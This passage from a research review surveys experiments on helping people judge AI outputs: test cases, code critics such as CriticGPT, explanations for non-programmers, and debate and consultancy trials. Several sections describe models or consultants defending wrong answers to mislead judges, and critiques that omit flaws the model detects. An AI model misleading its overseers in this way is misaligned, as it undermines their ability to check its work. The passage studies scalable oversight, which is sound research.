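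The method used to create the reference labels makes the tie with the experts less certain. Two of the researchers produced the labels by answering APEL's questions themselves and discussing their disagreements. Where their answers conflicted with a Spider query, they checked the query and replaced it if they thought their own was clearly better. They replaced 61 of the 240 queries, and the experts' score of 75% is the share they left unchanged. If none of the small databases exposed a fault in an expert's query, that fault could have stayed in the reference labels.

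There are also reasons to trust the corrections. The researchers kept the original label whenever the request was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes. Some of the errors are also easy to miss in the SQL but obvious when the table contains a case that the query mishandles. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query returned one name even if several people shared the lowest age. Another query was supposed to count each singer's concerts but left out singers who had given none.

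The method still depends on experts for the examples in the prompts, and on a model that can write a correct query. The researchers did not test whether training a model on the students' labels would improve it.

### Confirming an output or supplying it

The students picked from a list of outputs, which may be easier than working out an output unaided. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) compared the two tasks with 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and doctoral students. Most had more than five years' experience with Python. Unlike the students described above, the programmers could read and run the programs.

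Each task came with five short Python programs. Four were faulty programs by GPT-3.5 and one was correct. The participants had 15 minutes to say which program was right, if any. Each person did three tasks and used a different version of the assistant for each:

- The first version listed the five programs without further help.
- The second version began with two test cases and asked whether each one should pass or fail.
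- The third version showed only the inputs of these tests and asked the participant to supply the outputs.

After the tests, the second and third versions removed every program that contradicted the participant's answers.

The underlying tool, TiCoder, ranks tests higher the more evenly they split the programs. It runs each test on all the programs, counts how many pass and how many fail, and divides the smaller number by the larger. A test that two programs pass and three fail scores 2/3, and one that all five pass scores zero. An even split removes about half the programs whichever way the rater answers. If all programs are equally likely to be right and the rater never errs, this rule ranks tests in the same order as expected information gain. But for the experiment with people, the researchers chose the tests in advance so that each caught only one or two of the programs.

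Participants gave the right verdict 40% of the time with the bare list, 84% when they confirmed or rejected a shown output, and 64% when they supplied the output themselves. Only the 84% differed significantly from the 40%. Both versions with tests reduced reported mental load, from 45 points out of 100 to 28 and 30. The tests did not significantly change how long participants took.

One task shows why supplying an output can be harder than judging one. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the output 0 agreed that it was correct, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Their answer removed the correct program from the candidates, because TiCoder eliminates programs whose output differs from the rater's answer, whereas APEL only lowers their probability.

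Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and every participant rejected them. But one of these tests treated "Hello_world" as two lowercase words joined by an underscore, which is an easy mistake to spot. The experiment therefore does not show how often programmers would accept a wrong output that looks plausible.

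The study also doesn't separate the effect of judging tests from the effect of having fewer programs to inspect. Participants who judged the tests correctly had three or four programs left instead of five. That raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in five to at most one in three, which is too little to explain a rise from 40% to 84%. But the tool may have removed the incorrect programs that people found most convincing. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the tests and kept all five programs, or one that saw the shorter list without the tests.

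The difference between confirming outputs and supplying them is also uncertain, because only about five people did each task with each version. In the third task, everyone who confirmed or rejected outputs found the right program, while two of those who supplied outputs did not. Misjudged tests can't explain this difference, because everyone judged the tests correctly in both versions.

In simulations where the correct program answered for the user, supplying the correct output for a test worked better than confirming or rejecting a proposed one. On one benchmark, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time. This rose to 82% after the user confirmed or rejected one test, and to 85% after the user supplied one output. A supplied output gives more information than a "no" because it also rules out every program that gives some other wrong output. The people in the experiment made enough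 mistakes when supplying outputs to lose that advantage.

### Watching the values inside a program

A test case shows a program's inputs and outputs, but not what happens in between. Live programming editors display a program's values beside the lines that produce them and update the display whenever the code changes. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), 17 Python users, most of them students, had to choose among five AI-written suggestions. Eight had a live display, and nine had to run the code and print the values themselves.

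One task was to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string and break ties alphabetically. All five suggestions were wrong. Three of the nine people without the display accepted a wrong program, and none of the eight with it did. One of the three never ran the code. Another relied partly on a comment in the program that incorrectly described the code as breaking ties alphabetically.

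Five of the eight people with the display found the fault by noticing that two pairs had the same count. In the other group, only one person found it from such intermediate values. The display could reveal the fault only because the sample string contained a tie.

The second task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without the display, and nobody with it, ran out of time before they finished judging the suggestions. All six failures in the experiment occurred without the display, but with so few people the difference was not significant in either task (*p* = 0.206 for each).

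The evidence that the display reduced effort is somewhat stronger. In the data table task, people with the display spent 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for people without it. They also reported a lower load on four of five scales. In the letter-pair task, people with the display did not report a lower load, perhaps because all of them repaired the faulty code, while only two thirds of the other group did.

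### Counterexamples small enough to read

APEL's method of shrinking databases builds on earlier work with students who were learning to write queries. In *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples*, Miao, Roy and Yang (2019) started from a large database on which a student's query and the correct query gave different results. Their tool, RATest, searched for the smallest part of the database on which the results still differed. For 170 wrong queries from a university course, the parts it found averaged 3.5 records, from a database of 100,000.

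A large database helps find faults, even if a few records are enough to show them. Of the 170 wrong queries, a test database with 1,000 records exposed 111, one with 4,000 records exposed 167, and one with 100,000 exposed all of them.

In 2018, researchers offered RATest to a class of about 170 students for five of ten homework problems. If a student's query was wrong, the tool showed a small counterexample with both the query's output and the correct one. The students therefore did not have to work out the expected output, which is often the hard part for a rater.

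Nearly everyone solved the three easier problems with or without the tool. On the two harder ones, students who used it averaged 98 and 94 points out of 100, against 92 and 90 for those who did not. Students chose whether to use the tool, so its users may have scored higher because they were more diligent. Miao and colleagues argue that diligence should have helped on every problem. Students who used the tool on the hardest problem it covered also did better on a similar problem without it, but no better on a different kind of problem.

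The argument is reasonable, but the differences are small relative to how much the scores varied. Based on the published standard deviations, the gaps on the two harder problems are about 1.6 and 1.0 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Timing also mattered, since students who first used the tool on the hardest problem the day before the deadline averaged 87 points, less than those who never used it.

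Of the 120 students who used the tool on that problem, 26 never reached a correct query with it. A counterexample proves that a query is wrong but doesn't show how to fix it. This is a drawback for a student but matters less to a rater who only has to accept or reject the query.

Even a small counterexample can leave the cause of an error unclear. *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022) discusses a faulty query about bars, beers and prices. The query fails because of the order of the prices, whatever their values, but a concrete table has to contain particular prices. The paper proposes abstract tables that give only the conditions under which the query fails. These reveal more about the cause, but a rater has to read conditions instead of ordinary data.

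### More tests without more bugs found

All the aids so far rely on inputs that separate right programs from wrong ones, by design or by chance. Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, studied tests generated for a different purpose. Their tool, EvoSuite, is designed to produce tests that run as many of a program's branches as possible. A branch is one of the paths that a program can take at a decision point, and the share of branches that the tests run is called branch coverage.

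The researchers ran two controlled experiments with 97 people in total. In the first, 44 of the 49 participants came from a university computer science department and five from industry. Participants wrote tests for Java classes (self-contained units of code), each containing five planted faults. They either wrote the tests by hand or started from EvoSuite's tests. In the second experiment, each person tried both methods.

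EvoSuite increased coverage by up to 300%, but the people who used it did not find measurably more of the faults. A likely explanation is that EvoSuite has no description of what the code should do, so it takes the expected outputs from the code itself, faults included. The tester finds a fault only by noticing that an expected output is wrong.

With EvoSuite, testers had to check many outputs that the tool had recorded as correct. Fraser and colleagues observed that the testers seemed to spend most of their time analysing what the tool had produced. In the TiCoder experiment, participants judged only two tests, each of which separated some of the programs from the rest. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that the number of tests matters less than whether the rater's judgement of each one is useful.

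### Tests by the models of 2026

EvoSuite generated its tests by random variation and selection. Language models can also use a program's documentation and the conversation with the user, and their tests have improved a great deal. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, compared tests by Anthropic's Claude models with human-written tests from Django and Pandas, two large and long-established Python projects. The main set of AI tests came from a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from scratch over several weeks. The model had added most of these tests without being asked.

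Leith first undid the code change that had accompanied each test and checked whether the test then failed, as it should. Of Claude's tests, 96.6% failed, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because if the change had introduced a new function, undoing it removed the function and the test was bound to fail.

In a harder check, Leith planted small artificial faults in the code that each test had accompanied. Claude's tests caught 53% of them, Django's 48% and Pandas's 45%. When Leith planted faults more widely, in any code that a test ran, the figures were 46%, 50% and 46%. Claude's tests were not clearly weaker than the human ones on either measure.

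AI agents also reviewed the design of each test, and Leith checked the serious defects they reported. About 2% of Claude's tests had a serious defect, against 1.5% for Django and 0.3% for Pandas, but these percentages are based on a total of only 12 defective tests. One of Claude's tests was supposed to show that a function prefers an exact match to a partial one. The test data contained only one item, which matched both ways, so the test still passed after Leith disabled the exact match.

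Older models did worse in Quay, a program for storing and distributing software packages, where 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had serious defects, compared with 3.7% of those by later models. Leith also cites a 2024 paper by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, in which language models often mistook a program's actual behaviour for its intended behaviour and fewer than half of their expected outputs were right. Results from before 2026 are therefore weak evidence about the tests a current model can write. Leith's own results cover only Python and one family of models.

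Zhong and colleagues described one obstacle to extending their method beyond SQL, the need for an efficient way to find simple and informative inputs. Better tests remove that obstacle, but they don't establish what the output should be. Leith measured whether a test detects a change in the code, which a test can do perfectly even if it expects the wrong output. For example, a model that takes the pets request to be about names might write a test that expects "Alice" from the table with the two Alices. That test would fail as soon as anyone corrected the query, and under Leith's measure it would count as having caught a fault.

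## Experiments with written critiques and explanations

A summary of a short story can't be run on test cases the way a program can, so help for a rater judging it has to come in words. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of help in 2022 with GPT-3-style language models.

### More flaws found in summaries

The task was topic-based summarisation, which means summarising one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The researchers used human examples to train a model to write and critique such summaries. Raters then read a summary and listed every flaw they could find. Some did this without help, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore.

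Raters who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. For summaries written by the model, unaided raters found fault with 54% and gave an average mark of 5.6 out of 7, while aided raters found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Most of the extra flaws were minor, typically omissions, but aided raters also found more of the serious ones.

Critiques can lengthen a rater's list of flaws without improving the rater's judgement, because raters may accept false critiques. To test whether critiques help raters find real flaws, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and note the flaw they had hidden in each. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error and unlikely to be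 due to chance.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the flaws that raters listed were real. They accepted 73% of those listed without help and 71% of those listed with it. Raters listed more flaws with help, both real and false. Real flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the same figures imply that false ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

These raters could have done the whole task alone, since it took them ten minutes at most. They were instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the critiques mainly pointed out what they had skipped or overlooked. The critic was trained on critiques written by the same group of raters, so it was unlikely to raise points they could not follow. An expert's critique of a technical answer may be much harder for a lay rater to use.

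### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

A critic can only help with flaws it can put into words. To measure how much this matters, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then used the same model in two ways to choose the better one. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each summary contained a flaw, and the researchers kept the summary with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote critiques, people judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

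Summaries chosen by the model's probabilities were better than those chosen using its critiques, and larger models did not narrow the gap. If the model could explain every flaw it detects, the critiques should lead to choices at least as good, especially since people remove the false ones. The researchers concluded that the models probably had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

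The gap depends on the task. It also appeared in a logic puzzle where the model had to find values that satisfy a list of conditions, but critiques led to better choices than probabilities did when the models added six-digit numbers or answered reading questions. In both of the latter tasks, a valid critique only has to identify the wrong digit or answer and give the right one.

Part of the gap for summaries may come from writing style rather than unexplained flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor. This would improve its probabilities, but resembling a careless writer's style is not a valid objection to a summary. The models were also not trained with reinforcement learning, so the measurement is a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

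### CriticGPT and the programmers who used it

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to review computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The code came from ChatGPT's answers to real requests and was mostly in Python.

Training began with contractors inserting subtle bugs into the programs and describing each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of each altered program, rating whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it left out anything serious, whether it invented problems or dwelt on trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

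A false but convincing critique could therefore have earned a reward. The planted bugs reduced this risk because the contractor knew at least one thing that a good critique had to mention. When the researchers trained critics without planted bugs, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and the critics were much worse.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a user could get around the check by using a folder with a similar name. A folder called "/safedir2" would work, for example. A rater can follow this objection with very little technical knowledge. In the same critique, CriticGPT also warned about "symlinks", which are files that redirect to another location. A rater who has never heard of symlinks can't judge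 that part.

Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's to human ones more than 80% of the time for programs with planted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The natural bugs were easier for people to find because the researchers had taken them from answers in which an earlier rater had noticed a clear problem. Neither set contains the errors raters need the most help with, which are those that a model makes by itself and nobody notices.

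McAleese and colleagues came closer to studying such errors by sampling ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

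CriticGPT selected the answers that the reviewers saw, and its critiques may also have influenced their judgement, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Without a known correct verdict for each answer, nobody can say how many of the lower ratings were right.

The human code reviewers were much more expert than lay people, reporting a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the programs and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Even so, some of them did not know the particular software libraries involved, and they wrote fewer comments without the critic.

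The CriticGPT experiments provide little evidence on whether critiques would help lay raters judge code. A false bug report could do more harm to raters who can't test it by running the program.

### Invented errors

CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs and trivial problems much more often than the human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT without the special training. Length partly explains this, because a critique with ten objections is more likely than one with two to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a non-existent one.

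McAleese and colleagues devised a way to adjust the balance between catching bugs and inventing them. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each with the reward model used to train the critic, and added a bonus for every passage of code the critique flagged. With a larger bonus, they selected longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also invented more. They did not know which bonus would produce the best training data for the model under review. Finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a model at each setting, which was too expensive.

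The researchers also tested teams of one person and CriticGPT. The reviewer started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete them, edit them or add new ones. Reviewers commonly kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. The teams wrote more thorough critiques than people alone, but included more invented and trivial problems. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems. No setting of CriticGPT alone matched the teams' combination of thoroughness and accuracy.

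The reviewers thus helped mainly by removing bad comments, so a rater who can't tell a real bug from an invented one would contribute much less. The main comparisons also can't show how often a person with a critic would reject a correct program, because every program in them contained a known bug.

AI critics have improved since 2024, but they still raise false objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers, nearly all from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI agents. The scientists worked in the same subfields as the papers and assessed whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

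An agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combines all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but still scored well overall because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. The scientists also noted recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including poor knowledge of a subfield's customs and a tendency to exaggerate minor issues. The agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the limit may have helped the agents by forcing them to be selective.

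One of these AI criticisms included something close to a test case. The paper under review came with a program for simulating molecules. The AI reviewer objected that the program would fail if some of its stored molecular states became too similar, and reported that a small reproduction of the faulty step had crashed. A reader who can't follow the mathematics could still ask someone to run the reproduction.

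Even specialists can struggle to recognise a false criticism. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors, and lay raters would probably catch fewer. They also wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments.

### Reviewers who look only where the critic points

A critique can also draw attention away from flaws it doesn't mention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied this by having 29 experienced developers review short Java and Python programs with planted problems, from misleading documentation to faulty logic. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a list of exactly the planted problems. The researchers had written this list themselves but presented it as the work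 of an AI.

GPT-4's reviews mentioned an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as those who worked without help. The developers with reviews kept 89% of GPT-4's points and reported more problems in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 for those without help. But two outside developers judged GPT-4's additional points to be less serious than the planted problems.

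The help may have made so little difference because reading GPT-4's review replaced part of the developers' own search. In 24 reviews without help, developers commented on 484 different lines. In 24 reviews that started from a GPT-4 review, they commented on 371, mostly on lines that GPT-4 had already flagged.

Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted problem, but they did not save time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. A critic can therefore help a great deal if it finds much more than the reviewer does, as CriticGPT did, but it may add nothing if it finds about as much. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have written their own. They did not test this, but it would keep the reviewers' search independent.

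### Explanations for people who can't read the code

The participants in the CriticGPT and GPT-4 studies could all read code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied marketing and sales staff who had no professional experience of programming or data science. Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote programs to analyse 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company and explained its methods and results in plain language. The researchers corrected any explanations that did not accurately describe what the code did. Participants saw only the explanations.

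Ten people took part in the first survey. A highlighted note on each of the eight tasks warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, the participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions.

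Spotting many of these flaws did not require technical knowledge. For example, the AI's explanation of sudden peaks in sales left out the effect of holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonal sales are a basic part of marketing. They noticed errors in what the explanation contained more often than omissions.

Some of the technical details were accurate but useless to the reader. One explanation recommended a sales forecast because its mean squared error, about 134 million, was lower than a rival forecast's. Few people can tell whether 134 million is good, but its square root, about 11,600, is a typical size for the forecast's errors and could be compared with the sales figures. Several participants asked for charts or other concrete results, and one, a chief marketing officer, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

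For a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu divided new AI answers into clearly marked steps. In half of each person's tasks, they also listed two alternatives to the AI's choice at every step. They thought people might accept a decision because they hadn't noticed it or couldn't think of another option.

The steps seemed to make a clear difference for only one flaw, a simple one. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people who saw the steps noticed the flaw, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the answer also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed it. With groups this small, chance could explain either difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives *p* values of about 0.14 and 0.13.

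People who saw the alternatives found the most flaws in four tasks, but in three others they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. The flaws they found were often unrelated to the alternatives, so the lists may just have encouraged people to think harder. The alternatives were also often too technical, such as the suggestion that the AI could have used "support vector regression", which means very little to a marketing manager.

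Virk and Liu showed that a warning, a financial incentive and an accurate explanation are not enough for lay people to check a data analysis reliably. They did not test whether charts or concrete results would have revealed more flaws. The model was weak by 2026 standards, but that matters less here than in most studies, because the question was whether people could notice the flaws the model left.

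### Comments in the code

Explanations of code often take the form of comments, which are notes inside a program that describe what its parts do. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested whether comments make people more willing to use an AI's code. First, 173 people with JavaScript experience tried to solve a programming problem alone. They then received a solution by GPT-4, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked.

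The researchers measured adoption by comparing each person's final program with GPT-4's, ignoring comments. People who received commented code adopted more of it (*p* = 0.027). More experienced programmers were no less affected than beginners, although the researchers had expected them to rely less on comments. GPT-4 wrote the commented and uncommented versions in response to separate prompts, so differences in the code itself may also have affected adoption.

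Because all the solutions were correct, the experiment can't show whether comments help programmers notice faulty code or make them more likely to accept it. A comment that states what a line should do can help a programmer notice that the line does something else. But a false comment can mislead, as happened to one participant in the live programming experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues.

### Finding flaws and reaching the right verdict

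Most of these experiments count the flaws that people report in work known to be flawed. This measure favours people who object to a lot, because it doesn't record how much correct work they would reject. To record that, an experiment has to include correct answers and score the final verdicts.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, scored people by their final answers to multiple-choice questions. The participants came from a group of 32 graduates, mostly full-time data annotators. The questions were hard for them and came from a Chinese school-leaving examination in mathematics and a test for university English majors. Some people answered alone. Others saw two answers, with full working, by a Qwen2.5 model of 7 or 72 billion parameters. A third condition added two critiques by the same model, each comparing the answers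 and giving a verdict.

| Questions and model | Model's own answers | People alone | People with two AI answers | People with AI critiques as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 46% | 44% | 53% | 56% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 63% | 44% | 69% | 70% |
| English, 7 billion | 52% | 34% | 59% | 67% |
| English, 72 billion | 66% | 34% | 67% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the two answers, which raised accuracy by 9 to 33 points. The critiques changed it by −3 to +8 points. The percentages are consistent with 64 judgements per condition, so the 8-point change is five questions, which is less than one standard error. In mathematics with the smaller model, the critiques raised people's average confidence from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5, but their accuracy by only three points.

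Wen, Lou and colleagues interpret the results more favourably, because people who saw critiques usually did better than the critiques' own verdicts. This supports keeping a person in the process, but it doesn't show that the critiques improved the person's judgement. Critiques written by people seemed to help more. On easier mathematics questions, people comparing two human answers were right 82.5% of the time without critiques and 90.6% of the time with two human critiques.

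Checking raters' verdicts can also reveal harm that counting flaws would miss. In one part of the 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, raters saw up to three possible answers by Anthropic's model Sonnet, each with a short argument for it. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply choose the model's top answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%, against 62.5% without help). But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right.

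Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. In a set of tasks about detecting lies by AI models, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer in only 11% of the cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right. The comparison was not strictly randomised, so the arguments may not fully explain the fall in accuracy. Sonnet also wrote them without access to web search, and the largest fall, 26.3 points, came on a set of factual questions where a search would have helped.

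## Experiments with debate, consultancy and sandwiching

Conversation lets a rater do more than accept or reject a finished critique or explanation. The rater can also ask where a claim comes from, repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, or point out a mistake. In a 2022 sandwiching trial, Bowman and colleagues studied what non-experts gain from such conversations.

### Questioning an unreliable model

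Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model trained with RLHF to be helpful. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. After excluding the two people who outscored the model, four participants remained for each set. They answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 more without it.

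| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| The model, with the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both sets, people using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone at its best, so they contributed something of their own, and their notes suggest how. On exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts and definitions but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. On the stories, they asked the model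 for a quotation that contained the answer and looked it up in the text, or searched for an unusual word the model had used.

Help from the model also made people more confident, and on exam questions it made them overconfident. Their average confidence on those questions rose from 54% to 80%, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. When the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. On questions about the stories, calibration error fell from 17 points to 7, possibly because people could check the story but had no textbook for the exam questions.

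Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters would not. This probably didn't matter much, because their scores barely improved from the first half of the work to the second. A bigger limitation is that the model made mistakes without trying to mislead anyone, whereas in debate and consultancy somebody has the job of defending a wrong answer.

### Debates about a story the judge can open

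The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from showing judges arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, with up to three short quotations as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and pick one of the two answers.

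The workers alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further gain. In a later survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations had done significantly better than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments, which is understandable because half of the arguments defended a wrong answer.

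The writers had worked separately, so neither argument replied to the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Its judges, 16 freelancers who had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Wrong answers were slightly more common among judges who read both rounds of argument (20.7%) than among those who saw only the quotations from both rounds (17.5%), but the difference was not significant. It disappeared when the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

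Poor writing probably doesn't explain these results, because two people rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, and the average was above 7 out of 10. But the judges in these experiments could open the story themselves, and in the first experiment they could click on a quotation to see it in the text. A good quotation may have left them with little need for anyone's interpretation.

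### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran debates in which two debaters argued for different answers to a QuALITY question about a story the judge never saw. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's student debate team.

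Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). They had almost no other evidence, since in nine out of ten debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The two conditions were not perfectly matched, because the researchers introduced consultancy only in June, four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over time.

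The gap looks larger when judges are also scored on their confidence. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who says 50% at the outset scores −1. Saying 95% instead scores −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, so a few confident mistakes can cancel many correct verdicts. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies would therefore have scored better on average by answering 50% at the outset.

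Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was much worse at fooling judges, who chose the right answer in 87% of sessions when it defended the wrong one, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, judges were no more accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

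A year later, AI models could do the debating. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo on the same kind of question. For every turn, the model wrote 16 arguments, and the software kept the one that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the researchers limited both debate and consultancy transcripts to 900 words. They chose 21 of 30 recruits as judges, based on how well the recruits explained their verdicts and how much they agreed with one another, so the judges were better than a random sample would have been.

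These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test with other questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges could question the debaters in half of the debates and read finished transcripts in the other half. Accuracy was the same in both, so a developer who wants to use debate at scale can generate debates in advance and show each one to several judges. Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on a question, which raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%, depending on how they weighted the votes.

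The judges' confidence was also informative. Keeping only the verdicts from finished transcripts in which the judge was at least 75% sure would have left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Consultancy is a harsh comparison because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a model that answers freely is usually right more than half the time. A model with access to the story answered the questions correctly 92.5% of the time, more often than the judges in the debates. For a developer who trusts the model, asking it directly would take less work and be at least as accurate. Debate is meant for models that might mislead, but Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained in ways that favour honesty, and that debate might work less well with a deceptive model.

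### Quotations that software has checked

Both experiments depended on quotations that the judge could trust. The tool used by Khan and colleagues looks for an exact match to the quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees matching quotations marked as verified and all others as unverified, and is told not to rely on unverified ones. Without such a tool, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

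The check confirms only that the quoted words appear in the story. A debater could quote "the captain was a traitor" from the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain was a traitor", and the tool would pass it. The opposing debater can then quote the whole sentence. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge would have to suspect that something was missing and persuade the consultant to reveal it.

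This was the most common way for a consultancy to fail. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same in 74% of theirs. Mistakes in debates had other causes. In 67% of those that Khan and colleagues examined, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the matter. Such mistakes should become rarer as models get better at finding evidence, although better models will also be better at defending wrong answers. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge was at fault for stopping after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply.

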